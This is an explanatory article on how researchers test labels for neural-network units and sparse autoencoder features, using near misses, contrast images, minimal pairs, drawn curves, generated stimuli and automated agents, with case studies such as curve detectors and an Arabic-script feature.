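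The researchers edited questions from ten datasets, and on every dataset the model scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited questions than on the originals. To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, the researchers answered questions their colleagues had written for four of the datasets. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower than on the originals.

In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "talks" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A parser that scored 95.7 percent on a standard test got both sentences of such a pair right only 17.3 percent of the time. It seems to have treated each sequence like "demanded talks with" the same way, whatever came next. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test set would have revealed this, because any particular three-word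 sequence is rare.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers turn negative film reviews positive, and positive ones negative, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural classifier trained on the original reviews classified 79.3 percent of them correctly, but only 55.7 percent of the rewritten ones, when guessing would get about 50 percent. It had relied partly on features the workers left unchanged, such as the film's genre. BERT lost less accuracy on the rewritten reviews, but lost more than 30 percentage points on a similar test of whether one sentence follows from another.

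In these studies, researchers know the right answer and test whether the model gives it. A person testing a label, by contrast, can easily obtain the unit's activation on any input but doesn't know which description fits those activations.

### Eliminating rival labels

Take an invented SAE feature whose top-activating examples all contain "Monday". At least four labels fit these examples equally well:

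- the word "Monday", whatever it refers to;
- any day of the week, in any language;
- the start of a week, however expressed (assuming that weeks start on Monday);
- capitalised time words, meaning English words such as "Monday", "April" and "Easter" and their abbreviations, whatever they refer to.

More top examples with "Monday" in them would support all four. Progress requires inputs on which the labels disagree. In the notation used earlier, where $[\![E]\!]$ is the set of strings that a label $E$ covers, an input $q$ can separate two labels only if

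$$q \in [\![E_1]\!] \ \text{ and } \ q \notin [\![E_2]\!], \quad \text{or the reverse.}$$

The table gives five such inputs. Read strictly, as they are here, the labels mean that a unit fires on all and only the inputs that fit its label. A unit counts as firing on an input if it fires on any token of it.

| Test input | Labels removed if the unit fires | Labels removed if the unit is silent |
|---|---|---|
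| "Tuesday" | the word; start of a week | any day; capitalised time words |
| "Mon." | the word | any day; start of a week; capitalised time words |
| "lundi" (French for Monday) | the word; capitalised time words | any day; start of a week |
| "the day after Sunday" | the word | any day; start of a week; capitalised time words |
| "Monday.com" (a software company) | any day; start of a week | the word; capitalised time words |

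If the unit is silent on a random input such as "pizza", as it almost certainly will be, all four labels survive.

Testing "Tuesday" and "lundi" would be enough to choose among the four labels. A unit that fires on both fits "any day", one that fires on neither fits "the word", one that fires only on "lundi" fits "the start of a week", and one that fires only on "Tuesday" fits "capitalised time words". But every possible result favours one of the four, so this test could never show that all of them are wrong. With five inputs there are 32 possible results, and 28 of them contradict every label. For example, if a unit fired only on "Mon." and "Monday.com", the researcher would need a new label, such as "Monday in its English spellings".

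The table also shows that whether an input is a near miss depends on the label. "Monday.com" is a near miss for the label "any day of the week", because it resembles a day but isn't one. For the label "the word 'Monday'", it is an ordinary example.

If a unit fires on "the day after Sunday", the cause may be the word "Sunday" rather than the reference to Monday. "The day before Sunday" is a good comparison because it differs by one word and does not refer to Monday. A unit that fires on the first phrase but not the second is responding to more than the presence of "Sunday".

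The list also omits an obvious label, which is any reference to Monday, however it is worded. This label makes the same predictions as "the start of a week" for all five inputs, so no result in the table could separate the two. A sentence such as "The week opened with heavy rain" might, since it refers to the start of a week but not specifically to Monday. Someone would have to notice the missing label before looking for such a sentence.

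Researchers now apply this reasoning to concepts that are much less well defined than days. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, for example, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help find counterexamples to features labelled "reasoning".

### Why random negatives are weak

Random text is the easiest source of inputs without the concept, and for a rare concept it makes almost any label look precise. Suppose that a concept occurs in 1 token in 10,000, and that a unit fires on 90 percent of those tokens and on 0.1 percent of all others. The second figure sounds excellent. But in a million tokens the unit fires on 90 of the 100 that carry the concept, and on about 1,000 that don't:

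$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.08$$

When this unit fires, the concept is absent about 11 times out of 12. Yet a tester who tries 50 random tokens without the concept will probably notice nothing, because the chance of seeing no false positive at all is

$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$$

A tester would need about 3,000 random negatives to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one false positive. If the unit did not activate on any of them, the tester could conclude only that its false-positive rate is probably below 0.1 percent, the rate that gave a precision of 8 percent. Showing with similar confidence that precision is at least 90 percent would take about 300,000 random negatives with no false positives.

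Near misses focus the search for false positives on inputs likely to produce them. Suppose nearly all the false positives fall on the names of other days and months, which make up 2,000 of every million tokens, and the unit fires on half of these names. Ten names drawn from that group would then expose at least one false positive 99.9 percent of the time. This works only if the tester already suspects days and months.

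Reading a random sample of everything the unit fires on, rather than only the top inputs, avoids guessing. In this example, about 46 of every 50 such inputs would lack the concept. This method estimates precision on ordinary text better than any collection of near misses does. But even a large sample of real sentences would hardly show whether the unit responds to the word "Monday" or to the day, because the word nearly always names the day. Distinguishing the two requires an input such as "Monday.com", where the word appears but does not name the day.

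### Inputs chosen for silence

Low-activation contrasts look like near misses but serve a different purpose. Researchers choose a near miss because it lacks the concept, before they know how the unit will respond. They choose a low-activation contrast because it resembles a top-activating example but does not activate the unit, and they still have to determine whether it contains the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
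|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | Correct firing | False positive: only a near miss can land here |
| Unit silent | False negative: only a low-activation contrast can land here | Correct silence: either can land here |

Suppose the feature fires on "The shop reopens on Monday", and a search for similar sentences on which it does not fire finds "The shop reopens on Tuesday". If the draft label was "days of the week", the Tuesday sentence is a false negative, and the label should be narrower. The search may also find "The library reopens on Monday". That sentence is a false negative even for the label "Monday", which suggests that something else in the first sentence contributed to the activation.

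Near misses are useful for exposing labels that are too narrow. If the label is "Monday" and the unit fires on "Tuesday", the label needs widening. Low-activation contrasts are better suited to exposing labels that are too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatically written labels for SAE features tend to be too broad, and that negative sentences chosen for their similarity are more effective at refuting them.

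Low-activation contrasts can't test precision, because the researcher has picked inputs on which the unit doesn't fire. Even a thousand of them would include no false positives (inputs that make the unit fire but don't fit the label), no matter how many exist among other inputs.

Random inputs are even weaker evidence when they are chosen because the unit does not activate on them. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for labelling SAE features, used twenty random non-activating examples per feature in one of its tests. The test asks a language model to read a label and pick out the examples that activate the feature. The invented unit in the calculation above misses 10 percent of the mentions of its concept. If each example were 32 tokens long, the chance that any of the twenty contained a missed mention would be below 1 percent. Such examples can refute a label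 so broad that it fits random text, but not much else.

Once a researcher has used contrasts to refine a label, the same contrasts can't test it, because the label has already been fitted to them. Suppose a language model proposes 20 worthless labels, each with an even chance of being right about any given contrast, and the researcher keeps whichever label does best on ten contrasts. A particular label will get at least eight right only 5.5 percent of the time, but if the labels succeed or fail independently, the best of the 20 will do so about two times in three. On ten new contrasts, the chosen label would average five right.

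The safest order is to write the label, choose new inputs, record what the label predicts for each one, and only then look at the activations. Gardner and colleagues similarly advise people building contrast sets not to watch a model's outputs while editing questions, because their edits will drift towards that model's peculiarities. The corresponding mistake with near misses would be to keep adjusting a sentence until the unit responds as one hoped.

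### What near misses can't establish

A label that passes a near-miss test has been checked only against the alternatives somebody thought of. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. Nobody can list every input close to a given example, and they don't expect even experts to find all the gaps by intuition. The same limits apply to labels, and the missing "Monday" label is a mild example.

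Near misses can fail to reveal that a unit is polysemantic. Suppose someone gave the label "Korean" to the neuron from Bricken and colleagues that fires on Korean text and also on HTTP requests. The natural near misses would be Japanese and Chinese text, or English sentences about Korea. The neuron might not fire on any of them, so the label would seem accurate, and a tester would have no reason to try an HTTP request. A random sample of the inputs that make the neuron fire would quickly reveal the problem, so near misses should supplement such samples rather than replace them.

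Precision on a near-miss test can be much higher or lower than precision on ordinary text. The unit that fires on half of all names of other days and months has a precision of 8 percent on ordinary text. On a test with 50 mentions of the concept and 50 of these near misses, it would fire correctly 45 times and wrongly 25 times, for a precision of 64 percent. A second unit might fire on 90 percent of mentions of Monday, on every "Monday.com", and on nothing else. With 50 of each, its precision would be 47 percent. But if ten million tokens of ordinary text contained 1,000 mentions of the day and one of the company, its precision there would be 99.9 percent. This unit is nearly perfect for finding mentions of Monday, but the "Monday.com" result still matters to someone who wants to know what the unit represents, however rare the company's name is.

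Near misses that people write can also have their own regularities. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the same small classifier only on the rewritten reviews, it scored 89.1 percent on rewritten reviews and 62.5 percent on originals, nearly as bad a failure as in the other direction. When two people rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. A single set of near misses therefore reflects its writer's habits, and a unit that does not fire on one person's near misses may fire on another's.

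## How are near-miss and contrast stimuli made?

Researchers can search a dataset for contrast inputs, draw them to a specification, edit existing inputs, or have another model generate new ones. With each method, they try to change one property of an input and keep the rest fixed. The methods differ in how researchers decide that the rest is fixed, which affects what a result can show about a label.

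### Searching for similar images

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, a method for labelling units in the final layer of an image model. FALCON collects the images that activate a unit above a high threshold and crops each one to the region that contributes most to the activation. It uses CLIP, which turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings, to find the captions that best match each crop. Words that score well across the images become candidates for the label.

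Some of those words describe things that merely accompany the concept. To find them, FALCON looks for images that the model represents in much the same way as the top-activating ones, apart from the target unit. Let $h_j$ be the list of the layer's activations on image $j$, scaled to length 1. FALCON leaves out unit $i$ and averages the other activations over the top-activating images, which gives a profile $\bar h_{-i}$. Image $j$ counts as a low-activation contrast if

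$$h_{j,i} < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad h_{j,-i} \cdot \bar h_{-i} \ \ge\ 0.7$$

where $\epsilon$ is the unit's average activation. The rest of the layer stays roughly fixed, and the activation of unit $i$ drops.

For one unit, "white" and "dog" had the highest scores, 0.37 and 0.30, so "white dog" would have been the obvious label without the contrasts. But the low-activation contrasts also showed white dogs, so FALCON deleted both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a large sheepdog whose coat hangs in cords) and "corded".

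But the evidence doesn't justify the deletion. White dogs that don't activate the unit show that being a white dog isn't enough to activate it. Whiteness could still matter, because a unit that required both white fur and cords would give the same result. Settling this would take a brown komondor, which a search is unlikely to find because the breed is white.

FALCON also works for only a minority of units. About 20 percent had more than ten images above the threshold, and some of those had no apparent theme. One unit's top images included both mushrooms and water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues found that images which strongly activated two units at once had more in common, so they also labelled groups of units.

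Paid raters judged that 84 percent of FALCON's six top concepts per unit fitted the images. In another test, on 115 units, raters preferred FALCON's concepts 86 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for MILAN, an earlier method that learned from human descriptions. However, the raters had to choose the concepts that best described the top-activating images and not the low-activation ones, and FALCON selects concepts by the same criterion. They also saw the kinds of images that had produced the concepts, so the test doesn't show how well the labels predict activations on new images.

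### One partner for each image

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, kept FALCON's idea but objected to deleting whole words, since a word can be partly relevant. Their method pairs each top-activating image $x^+$ with one contrast:

$$x^- = \underset{x \,:\, a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, $\mu$ is its mean activation over the dataset, and $\phi(x)$ is the image's CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is higher for more similar embeddings. The contrast is the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below $\mu$.

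The rule measures image similarity with CLIP, an outside model, whereas FALCON uses the network under study. Paired images can therefore differ in ways that CLIP doesn't capture. The rule also has no minimum similarity, so it pairs every image with another even if the dataset contains no good match.

The first of the pairs' two uses is to suggest labels. The team gave a vision-language model a grid of nine top-activating images and asked for three concepts they all shared. In the contrastive version, the model also received a second grid with the nine partner images and had to name concepts present in the first grid but missing from the second. For one SAE feature, the top images showed women in various settings and their partners showed mostly men, and the contrastive labels centred on women.

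Across 200 features, the contrastive prompt produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 from the top-activating images alone. The contrastive labels also matched the features' activations on real images better for all but one of the models that wrote them, and the largest improvement was over 18 percent. The better match matters because variety alone doesn't make labels good, and random words would be even more varied.

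The second use is to choose among candidate labels. Suppose a unit responds to cartons, and its top-activating images mostly show cats sitting in cartons. Their average embedding may be closer to the word "cat" than to "carton". The method therefore removes some of what each image shares with its contrast:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared part to remove. The method adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the total.

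An invented example shows the effect. Let $c$ be the direction for cartons and $f$ the direction for felines, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. A picture of a cat in a carton has the embedding $0.6c + 0.8f$, and its contrast, a cat on a sofa, is simply $f$. The dot product is 0.8, so

$$v = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,(1-\gamma)\,f$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the cat has a larger weight than the carton. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the carton has the larger weight (0.6, against 0.4 for the cat), and with $\gamma = 1$ only the carton remains. If the two directions overlapped, the subtraction would also remove part of the carton.

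The cat on the sofa has the same limitation as the white dogs. It shows that a cat isn't enough to activate the unit, but the right label could still be "cat in a carton" rather than "carton". Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction can overemphasise "carton" in such a case. Testing the unit with an empty carton would help to decide between the two labels.

In one real example, nearly all the top-activating images for an SAE feature showed a spider on its web, and methods without contrasts produced labels such as "spider" and "garden spider". The new method used contrasts that contained spiders and insects but no webs, and it produced the label "spider web". The image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web without a spider, so the feature can activate without one.

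To test the labels, the team used a diffusion model, which turns a text prompt into an image, to make pictures of what each label describes. They then measured each unit's average activation on the pictures for its label, as a percentage of its maximum activation on real images. The table gives the results for two of the four sets of units.

| Method and candidate labels | Neurons in ResNet-50 | SAE features (TopK) |
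|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens (no contrasts), standard list | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Contrastive projection, standard list | 34.4% | 57.2% |
| Contrastive projection, with labels from the contrastive prompt added | 41.2% | 62.0% |

The projection extends SemanticLens. Its scores, averaged over all four sets of units and three lists of candidates, were 14 percent higher than those of SemanticLens and 6 percent higher than those of CLIP-Dissect, another common method. Part of the gain could come from giving more weight to strong activations, which SemanticLens doesn't do. But for the ResNet-50 neurons, the scores rose steadily as the team increased $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, so removing the shared part evidently helped.

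The advantage was mostly limited to strong activations. When the researchers compared labels with activations across ordinary photographs, a method that fits the whole range of activation did better, with an average correlation of 0.28 versus 0.24. Labels chosen through contrasts seem to describe what activates a unit most strongly, which may be only part of what it does.

### When the contrasts are too close

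The subtraction can also remove the concept itself. One SAE feature responded to elephants, and methods without contrasts labelled it correctly. Its contrasts were other animals that live in the same places. Full subtraction removed much of what elephants have in common with other animals, and the method chose the label "elephant tree", a plant. With partial subtraction ($\gamma = 0.5$), it chose "African elephant".

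A test on skin images had the same problem throughout. The researchers examined 64 SAE features of a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, using a dataset of about 25,000 close-up photographs. These all look much alike, and the average similarity between the top-activating images and their contrasts was 0.96. If a pair of embeddings has a similarity $s$, full subtraction leaves a vector of length

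$$\sqrt{1 - s^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$$

so most of the original embedding disappears, along with much of the information about the concept. With the standard list of labels, full subtraction did worse than SemanticLens: its labels had a correlation of 0.12 with the activations, against 0.18. Half subtraction gave the best result in the study, 0.25, once the candidates included labels written from the contrasts.

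Similar images were still useful for some features. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to photograph hair and scalp. The contrast images came from the same technique, so the technique couldn't explain the difference in activation. The full projection gave the label "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

Very similar contrasts are therefore good for comparing images one pair at a time, but bad for a method that subtracts whatever the two images share. The best value of $\gamma$ depends on the dataset, and Bouanani and colleagues don't yet have a principled way to choose it.

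### Searching for similar sentences

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi applied the idea to text by choosing negative sentences similar to those that activate an SAE feature. The topic and much of the wording stay roughly the same while the activation varies.

A hypothetical feature might fire only on the word "plaintiff" but have the label "legal language". A search for similar sentences would find some about judges and defendants, and the label would wrongly predict that the feature fires on them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that their close negatives expose biases in existing interpretability methods.

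They also changed how labels are written. Each label has separate components, which is useful for polysemantic features because no single phrase covers everything such a feature responds to. A program builds each label by refining it repeatedly in a branching search. Both changes improved the labels.

This kind of search is harder to use with text than with whole images, because an SAE feature in a language model has an activation at every token, while the search compares whole sentences. Two sentences about the same trial could differ in a dozen words, any of which could explain why only one sentence activates the feature. Similar sentences can suggest what to test, but a controlled comparison usually requires someone to write or edit the text.

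### Drawing the stimuli

If a concept is simple enough, researchers can make every stimulus from scratch. The classic example is *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which studied ten neurons in an early layer of GoogLeNet. Each seemed to respond to curves at a different orientation. But many of the images that most strongly activated one neuron, 3b:379, were of clocks, so someone might have concluded that it detected clocks.

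The team wrote a program to draw curves, varying only their orientation and radius, and recorded the neuron's activation for each combination. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images, so a curve with no clock around it was clearly enough to activate the neuron. In other drawings, the team varied the colour or filled in the shape, which made little difference.

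A tuning curve plots activation against one property of the stimulus, and neuroscientists have long used such curves to study cells in the visual system. When the researchers plotted activation against orientation, each neuron's curve had a single bump around its preferred angle. As one neuron's activation fell, another's rose, and together the ten neurons covered nearly the full circle.

The neurons also responded weakly to straight edges at the right orientation, so they might have been detecting any shape with that orientation rather than curves. To test this, the team drew angles, which are good near misses because two straight lines can roughly follow a curve without bending smoothly. An angle activated a neuron when either side lay along the neuron's preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides followed that curve as closely as possible.

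The researchers then rounded off the corner in steps, and the neuron's peak activation rose with each step. This is evidence for the label as a claim about degree, meaning that the neuron responds more strongly the more a shape resembles a curve. A simple comparison of curves with angles would have shown only that the neuron responds to both.

Drawing so many shapes also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. An experimenter with only two drawings might have mistaken such a jump for a meaningful preference.

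*High-Low Frequency Detectors* used tuning curves for neurons that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. Such places are often the edges of objects, but the neurons also fired at changes in detail where there was no object edge, so "object boundary" would have been the wrong label. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later reconstructed the curve neurons' detection algorithm from the network's weights, which supports their label without relying on a choice of stimuli.

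The team expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them, and few labels will ever get that much attention. Curves are also unusually easy to describe with numbers, whereas nobody knows which two parameters to vary to make a passage slightly more deceptive or to give it slightly more reasoning.

### Changing one word

In text, the closest equivalent is a minimal pair. EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" too narrow. A minimal pair can change only the preceding word, by replacing "don't" with "please", or only "stop", by replacing it with "go".

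It is better to make both changes, separately and together. The table shows invented activations for two units, measured at the last word.

| Phrase | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | 8 | 8 |
| "please stop" | 0 | 5 |
| "don't go" | 0 | 3 |
| "please go" | 0 | 0 |

The two units have the same activation on "don't stop", but they work differently. Unit A needs both words. Unit B responds to each word independently, and its activation on "don't stop" is the sum of the two responses. One number captures the difference:

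$$I = a(\text{don't stop}) - a(\text{please stop}) - a(\text{don't go}) + a(\text{please go})$$

Unit A has $I = 8$, and unit B has $I = 8 - 5 - 3 + 0 = 0$. A label for the combination fits unit A, while unit B's label must mention both words separately. The same design would work for cats and cartons, with pictures of a cat in a carton, a cat alone, an empty carton and neither.

Word order also matters. Most current language models read from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. For example, "Monday.com" could serve as a near miss for the label "Monday, the day". If the model receives "Monday" and ".com" as separate tokens, a unit's activation on "Monday" cannot depend on the ".com" that identifies the company. The unit might still distinguish the company from the day if the clue came first, so a fairer test is "She plans her projects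 in an app called Monday". BERT reads in both directions, so the order matters less for it.

A one-word edit can also change more than one property of the model's input. Two words of similar length may contain different numbers of tokens, which shifts the position of everything that follows. The replacement may also be much rarer than the original. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing replacements with the same number of tokens and a similar frequency, and by testing several replacements for each word.

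Other edits add words instead of replacing them. Ma, Liang and colleagues insert words typical of supposed reasoning features into text that contains no reasoning. Researchers also use grammatical minimal pairs, such as a correct sentence and the same sentence with the wrong verb form, as inputs for ablation experiments.

### Having a model make the stimuli

A model can write text to fit a label much faster than people can write pairs by hand. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to label SAE features and compares its labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but text generated from that description didn't activate the feature. The trained model's label named the Dart programming language and specific terms from it, and text generated from that label activated the feature strongly.

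A second feature had the old label "third-person singular verbs", and text written to fit that label also failed to activate the feature. The actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. A person who saw only a few examples could easily have made the same mistake, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

These tests keep the label fixed and vary everything else the generator is free to choose. They are good at exposing false negatives, and therefore labels that are too broad, but they can't show that a label is too narrow, because every generated text is supposed to fit it. A generator may also repeat words in the label, such as the names of Dart packages, so a high activation may show only that those words are enough to cause it.

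*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) starts from the activating examples instead of the label. A language model writes new text that resembles them, and the researchers check whether the feature fires on it. This can expose false negatives even if the feature has no label.

An image generator can make images that a dataset lacks. An editing model could turn the komondor brown, or remove the cat from the carton and leave the carton in place. A photograph edited this way usually matches the original more closely than any image a search would find.

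Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their system, MAIA, is a vision-language model with tools for retrieving a neuron's top-activating images, generating images from prompts it writes, editing existing images and measuring the neuron's activation on the results. MAIA proposes a hypothesis, writes a short program to test it and revises the hypothesis based on the result, repeating these steps until it gives a final answer.

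MAIA's tests can separate causes that occur together in the data. One experiment used a classifier trained to recognise four dog breeds from computer-generated images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. MAIA looked for neurons that responded to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only those neurons was much more accurate when the backgrounds changed, and nearly as accurate as one fine-tuned on a balanced set of images.

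Nobody knows the correct descriptions of real neurons, so the team also built artificial ones. Each combined two vision models to detect a concept the researchers had specified in words. MAIA's descriptions matched the correct ones about as well as human experts' descriptions did. The test is a little easy, because every artificial neuron responds to something that a short phrase can describe, and many real neurons may not.

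Researchers still use MAIA. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a version that tries one to three prompts or edits at a time and has at most 25 rounds to reach a conclusion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's code to find which visual attributes a model relies on. Agents have also begun to label features in language models. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes one such project, which began with a manual check of labels from EleutherAI's standard tool. Of the first 50 features in one SAE, 38 percent had a faulty label.

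Someone still has to test an agent's final label on new inputs, as with any label refined through contrasts. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) separates writing a description from testing it, for neurons in the macaque visual cortex. Its first stage uses natural images from both ends of a neuron's response range to write descriptions of what excites and suppresses the neuron. The second generates new images from those descriptions and checks whether they have the predicted effect. Both stages use a "digital twin", a computer model of the visual cortex, in place of the real neurons, so an error in the model could affect both the descriptions and the test.

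### Checking the stimuli

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of a faulty stimulus for a discovery about the unit. Before running the test, they need to check that the edit changed only what they meant it to, that the edited stimulus is still a plausible input, and that the concept is present or absent as intended.

Edited images are hard to check by eye. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that invisible changes to pixels may cause large changes in a model's predictions. Their method therefore searches for edits only among images that a generative model can produce. An ordinary editing model that removes a cat may also redraw the carton slightly, and the unit might respond to that change.

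Making an irrelevant edit with the same tool is one way to estimate how much the editing process itself affects a unit's activation. Suppose the activation is 8 on a photograph of a cat in a carton and 5 after the editor removes the cat. If repainting the wall in the original photograph lowers the activation to 5.5, the editing process may account for most of the drop. If repainting the wall leaves it at 7.9, the cat probably mattered. Repeating the test on many photographs gives a better estimate, since a single image may be unusual.

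For text, a language model can give a rough measure of how natural an edited sentence is. Perplexity is the usual one. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Higher values mean more surprising text. If the near misses have a much higher perplexity than the sentences that contain the concept, a unit may be responding to odd wording and not to the concept. But a strange sentence isn't necessarily a bad test. "The day after Sunday" is an unusual way to refer to Monday, and that is why it is useful. The solution is to include sentences that are equally unusual on both sides of the comparison, and not to throw out every surprising one. It also helps to calculate perplexity with a different model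 from the one under study.

Neither check can establish whether the concept is present, so researchers need people to judge that without knowing how the unit responded. In the study of curve neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and images with no curve. The groups matched different levels of activation well, but the neuron also fired on many images in which he had seen no curve.

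When the team highlighted the parts of those images that had activated the neuron, many contained faint curves. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The correction was reasonable, but the team rechecked images because the neuron had fired on them, which could only make the neuron look better. A fairer procedure would give a second judge a mixture of images on which the neuron had and hadn't fired, without saying which were which.

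Such errors can matter a lot in a small test. If 5 of 50 near misses actually contain the concept, a perfect unit will fire on all 5 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Judges should find and remove these cases before anyone looks at the activations.

More than one judge is better, but high agreement can be deceptive. Suppose two judges look at a set of near misses and each answers "absent" 95 percent of the time, completely at random. They will still agree on

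$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

or about 90 percent of the items. Mixing in an equal number of inputs that do contain the concept prevents judges from agreeing simply by giving the same answer every time. If they answered at random in equal proportions, they would agree only half the time.

Careful judges may still disagree about particular inputs. One might count the company name "Monday.com" as a mention of Monday, and another might not. Adding more judges won't settle this, because the label makes no prediction about such names unless it defines whether they count.

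## Which feature labels have survived hard counterexamples, and which have not?

A program can identify examples of a few concepts without a judge. Arabic script is one, because the Unicode standard reserves blocks of character codes for it. Bricken and colleagues labeled a feature as responding to Arabic script and defended the label at length. The feature comes from an SAE with 4,096 features, which they trained on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

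### The Arabic-script feature

The researchers scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole, then compared the scores with the feature's activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature activates at all. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation is above 5.

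For such a rare concept, 0.81 is better than it sounds. Even if the feature fired on every Arabic token, its false positives could make up no more than

$$0.0013 \times \frac{0.19}{0.81} \approx 0.0003$$

of all tokens, or about 3 in 10,000. If it misses some Arabic tokens, the share is smaller still. Even at the weak end, Arabic script turns up about 190 times as often as it does in the training data. Bricken and colleagues also weighted each activation by its strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text.

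The feature also fires on Persian and Urdu, which use the same script, so "the Arabic language" would be the wrong label. Arabic written in Latin letters would also test whether the feature responds to script or language, because it keeps the language and changes the script.

The evidence for sensitivity is weaker. In a random sample of examples, the feature failed to fire on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic for "the". When a character is split into several tokens, the feature fires only on the last one. These are false negatives for the label "Arabic script", but the researchers found another feature that fires on "al-" and one that fires on the first token of a split character. The SAE has evidently divided the script among several features, and a strict label for this one would have to list the exceptions. The team also reports a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation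 and the script score over 40 million tokens, a measure that reflects both false positives and false negatives.

An SAE learns only from a model's activations, so a feature could reflect patterns in the training text without affecting what the model does. To rule this out, the researchers set the feature to zero while the model read Arabic. The model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse, and the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and set the feature to its highest observed value, the continuation changed to match the label.

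The SAE does not seem to have merely rediscovered a neuron. Only one of the model's 512 neurons had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, of which one was in Arabic, one in Cyrillic and 18 in English. The neuron whose activations matched the feature's most closely fired on a mixture of non-English languages. The team then trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights. An SAE on that model had a very similar feature, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first.

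Few labels have this much evidence behind them, and the researchers admit that they picked features that would be easy to analyse. They couldn't have written a simple formula for text about fantasy games, for example. Even their formula for DNA sequences, such as long strings of A, T, C and G, was sometimes wrong. It missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters. The DNA feature fired on these, so some of its apparent false positives were errors in the test. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA.

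### Errors in code

Programming errors, unlike the characters of a script, have no standard list against which to check a feature label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and had to defend some of their labels with a series of test inputs. One feature, from an SAE with about a million features, fired on a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". That example fits several labels, and the team used further inputs to distinguish between them.

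| Test input | Result | Label it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in the languages C and Scheme | Fires | "bugs in Python" |
| Typos in English prose | Silent | "typos" |
| Division by zero, or invalid input to a function | Fires | "typos in code" |

The team settled on the label "errors in code", though they hadn't shown that the feature covers every kind of error and suspected that many features each cover some kinds. Steering results were consistent with the label. When the team raised the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message, and when they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

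These tests eliminate rival labels, as in the invented "Monday" example. They are persuasive but limited, since they consist of a handful of examples with no rates reported. The feature's top-activating examples also suggest a rival label that the table doesn't cover. Several contain code written to fail on purpose, with names such as "thisFunctionCrashes", "hahahaICrash" and "notAValidPythonModule". A feature for code containing text that signals failure would fire on all of these. The "rihgt" function counts against that label because nothing in it mentions failure, but one example is weak evidence.

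Two further near misses would help: a function called "thisFunctionCrashes" that runs without error, and a program that spells the variable "rihgt" everywhere, so that the misspelling causes no error. The second would separate misspellings from errors more cleanly than English typos do, because English prose differs from code in many other ways.

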